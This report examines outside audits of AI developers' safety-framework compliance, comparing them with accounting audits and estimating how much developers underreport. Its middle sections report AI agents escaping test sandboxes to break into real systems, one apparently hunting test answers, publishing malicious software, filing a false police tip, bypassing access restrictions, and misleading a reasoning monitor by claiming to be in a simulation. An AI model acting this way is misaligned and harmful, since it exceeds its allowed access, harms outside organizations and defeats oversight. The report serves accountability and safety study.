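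Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

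Outsiders cannot see an accounting firm's working papers either, so they have to trust its opinion. But PCAOB inspectors can read those papers and criticize the audit. In METR's case, even a parliamentary committee has to request access from the company that METR was assessing.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, meaning whether the models do what their developer intends. OpenAI had already invited outsiders to test its models before release. For GPT-5, it lists outside tests of abilities such as deception, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. These tests supplemented OpenAI's own tests under its Preparedness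 Framework but did not check whether OpenAI had followed the framework.

The new agreements give outside assessors more access to the company. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of earlier training and test runs, and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They use this access to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

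Transluce's work is close to examining the design of a control. If the tests could not detect a deceptive model, OpenAI might follow its framework perfectly and still learn nothing from the results. But Transluce has not undertaken to check whether OpenAI ran every test it promised, or what OpenAI did when a model failed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will mostly study how models behave. They will examine whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could tell. They will also study models that OpenAI uses internally, which tests before release cannot cover.

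Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which only covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This makes Transluce more financially independent than an accounting firm, whose client pays its fees, but it has less freedom than such a firm in other respects. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

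Two of the terms partly make up for this. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal auditor can similarly bypass management by going to the audit committee, but in both cases the public depends on what the directors do with the information.

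OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

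OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise.

The limit on conversations would seriously hamper a compliance review, which depends partly on staff explaining what they do in unusual cases. An OpenAI engineer might know that the team skipped a test before a rushed release, but be unwilling to mention it if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

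### Proposals for checking compliance

Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), proposes that developers start with an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, like the third line in the Three Lines Model. The team could find procedures that do not work, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that the team would slow work down and that senior managers could gain control of it.

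Internal auditors would be well placed to answer some compliance questions, because they would be there when staff decided to skip or delay a test. But evidence from ordinary companies suggests that internal auditors may hesitate to criticize senior managers, and the public would not normally see their findings.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer assess whether a developer is following its safety framework. They set out the choices a developer would face, including who does the review, what evidence the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance and how much to publish. For each choice they describe a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a developer could start small.

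The choice of what to publish matters most to outsiders. If a developer commissions a review and keeps the findings private, the review may improve compliance, but customers and regulators learn no more than they would from an internal audit. Homewood and colleagues expect some of the benefit of a review to come from reassuring people outside the company, and that requires at least a published conclusion.

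Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. A developer that fully complied with a weak framework could therefore still get a poor result.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit at the first level examines particular systems over a limited time. At the fourth level, auditors verify continuously and use methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Public company audits have no such scale, so an opinion from a firm that inspectors often criticize looks much the same as any other. Assurance levels would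 make it harder for an AI developer to present a six-week audit as equivalent to one with a year of full access.

Two federal proposals would rely more on the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a program to test advanced models, and would bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part. The bill mainly addresses whether models are dangerous, while Amodei's plan could also cover compliance if the evaluators' legal duties matched the September pledge.

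The table places each arrangement by the kind of check it most resembles, and by whether it covers the developer's compliance:

| Arrangement | Closest equivalent | Covers compliance with the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports under SB 53 | Self-assessment | Yes, but with no required conclusion |
| Yearly framework assessments under the EU Code | Self-assessment | Yes |
| Schuett's proposal | Internal audit | It could |
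| METR's reviews of risk reports | Opinion on the developer's claim | Only in part, as with the early warning threshold |
| METR's access at Anthropic since October | Direct opinion | Promised |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Direct opinion on some of the developer's tests | Not as such |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Direct opinion on model behavior | No |
| Homewood and colleagues' proposal | Direct opinion | Yes |
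| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Both kinds of opinion | Yes, and with outside standards too |

### Vague commitments, cost, secrecy and scarce assessors

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because developers do not make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Readers of an audit would therefore have to trust the auditor's judgment.

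This objection is strong against audits of whether a model is safe, but weaker against compliance reviews, because many commitments concern plain facts. A reviewer doesn't need a perfect measure of risk to find out whether a developer tested a model before releasing it. But the commitment to have "sufficient" safeguards also calls for judgment. A reviewer could easily confirm that OpenAI installed the safeguards, yet have little useful to add about whether they were sufficient. Developers might also respond to compliance reviews by making their commitments vaguer, since vague commitments are harder to break.

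Cost is a smaller problem for large AI developers than for exempt companies. Six reviewers working 2,000 hours each, at the $616 an hour that the SEC used to value staff time, would cost about $7.4 million a year. That is 1.5% of revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53 counts as large, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. The reviewers would also take up the time of the developer's researchers, which may matter more to a company racing its competitors. Homewood and colleagues count the added burden among the drawbacks of their proposal.

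The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. The more a reviewer sees, the more a thief could steal or a careless employee could leak, and Homewood and colleagues list information security as another main risk. Reviewers can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR and Transluce do.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. METR (2026) examined the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and thought disclosing each one would have had some downside for the company without significantly improving the public's understanding. Compliance findings should need fewer redactions than findings about research. For example, a reviewer could publish that a developer completed nine of the ten tests its framework requires without revealing how the tests work. Where the evidence must stay secret,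 a government inspector could read it in confidence and check the reviewer's reasoning, as the PCAOB does with audits.

There are also very few qualified reviewers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gyges considers it too small to meaningfully check even one of them. Gyges also doubts its independence, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. METR discloses these ties itself and has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, but having more qualified reviewers would make such conflicts easier to avoid.

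More people could review compliance than could test for dangerous capabilities, because checking dates, approvals and records is ordinary audit work. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. A review team might need only a few AI specialists to decide whether a test was done properly.

More reviewers would not solve the other problem Gyges raises, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A company that needs attestation can dismiss its auditor, but it must disclose any recent disagreements and hire another. A developer that invites evaluators voluntarily could stop inviting them. Doing so would be more embarrassing for Anthropic and the other companies that pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a law like the one Amodei proposes could prevent it.

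## How much underreporting to expect from AI developers

Outsiders have rarely checked whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, to the shortage of public information and to the lack of standardized external audits. So nobody has counted the lapses that developers leave out of their own reports. One way to guess is to argue from Section 404:

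1. Organizations that assess themselves without an outside check report fewer problems than they have.
2. The causes are general and do not depend on anything peculiar to accounting.
3. AI developers share those causes.

If all three premises are true, AI developers should be expected to underreport.

The Section 404 evidence supports only a weak form of the first premise. Perhaps five to nine in every 100 exempt companies wrongly report effective controls, and several studies found no difference between exempt and audited companies. Managers may miss a much larger share of individual weaknesses, but no one has measured that share at exempt companies. It is the number that matters most for AI, because the public needs to know whether a developer kept each of its promises, which a single overall verdict would not show.

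The second premise is easier to accept, because any organization can fail to find a problem, underrate its severity or withhold it. How often this happens depends on the organization's skill, incentives and who else is watching. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI developers resemble small listed companies in these respects.

### Finding problems

Large AI developers have far more money and technical skill than a typical exempt company. They can also save transcripts of an AI agent's reasoning and actions and search them later, while the oven maker has no comparable record of its accounting department's work.

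In 2026, developers had such records but did not always read them in time. That July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to its test. Beardslee, in *Episode II*, dates Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion to about two weeks before July 30. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, so Hugging Face seems to have gone public first.

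OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The exercises required the models to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

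The earliest of these cases dated from April. Anthropic and its partner had not noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran or reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of test runs the search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. The first search had found three of the four break-ins now known, but four cases are too few to give a useful rate, and the same company did both searches. Still, Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing for an outside reviewer, which fits the SEC's suggestion that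 the prospect of an audit makes managers more careful.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another set of cases when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

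In a less serious case, the people concerned took longer to find out. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Сизов reports that Anthropic discovered this and similar cases in a review that began in July.

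| Case | Who found it | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face seems to have gone public first | OpenAI's account followed within about a week |
| Mythos 5 goes beyond a test by AISI | AISI | Anthropic's assessment came 11 weeks after AISI's report |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months from the earliest break-in |
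| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | More than seven months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic, in a review of its models' activity | 12 weeks |

Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins six days after finding them, so nearly all of the delay in disclosing them came from not looking for them. The 12-week delay for the police tip is harder to interpret. It could include time spent finding the tip, investigating it and deciding what to publish, and only the last would suggest any reluctance to disclose.

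Most of these cases involve Anthropic, but that does not make it the worst offender. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models in September, according to Fortune. A developer that never searched its transcripts, or never published what it found, would not appear in the table. Exempt companies' reports have the same problem.

Developers also face misleading evidence. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the break-ins. They would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

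Developers are therefore better equipped than a small company to find problems, but they have far more activity to examine and less experience of what can go wrong. I would be surprised if their first searches usually found everything.

### Grading them

In its July 30 report, Anthropic judged the first three break-ins to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed how the tests were set up, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

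Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

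Anthropic's first grade was too lenient, like many of the managers' grades in Bedard and Graham's study. The grade also made Anthropic look better than OpenAI, whose incident Anthropic contrasted with its own in the same report. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the break-ins quickly and had time for only a preliminary analysis. It later corrected the grade in public, which exempt companies have little reason to do. By then METR had agreed to investigate, so Anthropic may also have expected someone else to correct the grade if it did not.

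Unlike small companies, AI developers have the disadvantage of lacking a common scale for severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers cases like the police tip, calls them "significantly less severe" than the break-ins. In other cases in that report, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. This protects the organizations but makes it hard for readers to check the severity rating.

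### Disclosing them

Anthropic could probably have kept the first three break-ins quiet for longer, since the victims it reached had not noticed them, but it contacted all three within days. Developers that present themselves as careful have a reputation to protect, and reporters follow them much more closely than they follow a typical exempt company. A leaked incident may do more damage than one the developer announces.

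Developers also have reasons not to report weaknesses, since doing so could put off customers or investors, or strengthen the case for stricter laws. Rice and Weber found that companies with a greater need for outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, and developing advanced AI takes a lot of capital.

Disclosure also depends on whether employees feel free to speak. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons.

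The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

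Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies said. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with its outside assessors.

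### Promises that developers may have broken

A break-in, like an error in a company's accounts, suggests that a control failed but does not show which one. It does not prove that the developer violated its safety framework.

Developers have admitted a few lapses in following their own frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of its own compliance. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, been unclear about how to record changes to other evaluations, and run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The testing lapse is potentially the most important, because a test that underestimates a model could lead a developer to apply weaker safeguards than its framework requires. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had missed larger lapses.

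Outsiders have alleged more serious breaches. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do.

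The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised. An outside reviewer with full access to the company might not have settled the disagreement, because the answer depended on a sentence that OpenAI had written and could later change.

### Studies that score developers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government, mostly in 2023. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 scored zero.

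A score of zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so these scores do not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect.

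In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks themselves against 65 criteria for good risk management. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so the median was about 18%. These scores measure how much developers promise, so a developer with a very low score could still keep every promise in its framework.

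The nearest thing to a measurement of underreporting is a study of changes to the frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and checked whether developers' accounts of each revision, such as changelogs and announcements, identified the material changes. Because both versions are public, Zhu could count all the changes, including those the developers did not mention.

Developers' accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes. They left out 30% entirely and described others only vaguely. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

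If developers were merely careless, they should overlook favorable and unfavorable changes about equally often, so the difference suggests that they prefer to publicize favorable ones. However, an AI model did the first round of classification, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. Reporting also varies between developers. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change since version 2.2 of its framework, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The 64% cannot be used to estimate unreported violations, because a developer that gives an incomplete account of its new rules is not necessarily hiding violations of them.

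### Why the accounting rates do not carry over

Companies subject to Section 404 all use the same definition of a material weakness. AI developers have no equivalent shared definition, so one developer might report a skipped test as a serious lapse while another treats it as a permitted exception. If a developer drops a commitment before anyone checks whether it was met, its compliance record may also improve even though its behavior hasn't changed.

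AI development also has nothing like a financial restatement. A developer that skips a safety test may never face a consequence that would reveal the omission, and it has no general duty to correct earlier claims of compliance in a form that researchers could count.

There are so few developers that the rate of false claims would be hard to estimate even with perfect data. If Ge and colleagues' estimate of 9.3% applied to the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu studied, about one would wrongly claim to comply on average, but there would be a 31% chance that none did. If reviewers examined all twelve and found no false claims, the underlying rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

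Some differences should make developers report more than exempt companies do, including their resources, detailed records, press attention and willingness to publish some incidents voluntarily. Vague and changeable rules should make them report less. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so even saying whether developers underreport more or less than exempt companies would be a guess.

### What can be predicted, and what would give a rate

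Developers' own reports probably omit some lapses, often because nobody found them or because staff rated them as less serious than they were. Developers will probably find more lapses once outside evaluators start looking, so a rise in reported lapses would not necessarily mean that developers had become less careful. Adverse opinions rose in the same way when inspectors put pressure on auditors. Developers will probably also find it easier to admit a missed deadline than insufficient safeguards, which would call their judgment into question.

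Researchers could estimate a rate of underreporting by counting commitments instead of companies. Zhu identified 61 commitments in one version of Anthropic's framework, so the twelve developers may have several hundred in total. Each developer would publish a list of the commitments it had failed to keep. A reviewer would then check a random sample of all its commitments, including those it claimed to have kept.

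Suppose reviewers check 600 commitments and find that developers broke 60 but reported only 24 of those, a reporting rate of 40%. The reviewers could then check internal records to see how many of the other 36 the developers had missed, wrongly graded as compliant or knowingly withheld. The estimate would be less precise than one based on 600 separate companies, because a developer with one broken commitment is more likely to have others.

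Reviewers would miss some lapses too, but researchers can estimate how many both parties missed if the developer and the reviewer search separately. Suppose the developer finds 20 lapses and the reviewer finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The developer found two-thirds of the lapses the reviewer found, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five that both missed. If some lapses are hard for anyone to find, the true number will be higher.

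METR could try a version of this with the break-ins. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period in which the known incidents occurred, so METR could search them without starting from Anthropic's list, then check how much its own list overlaps with Anthropic's.
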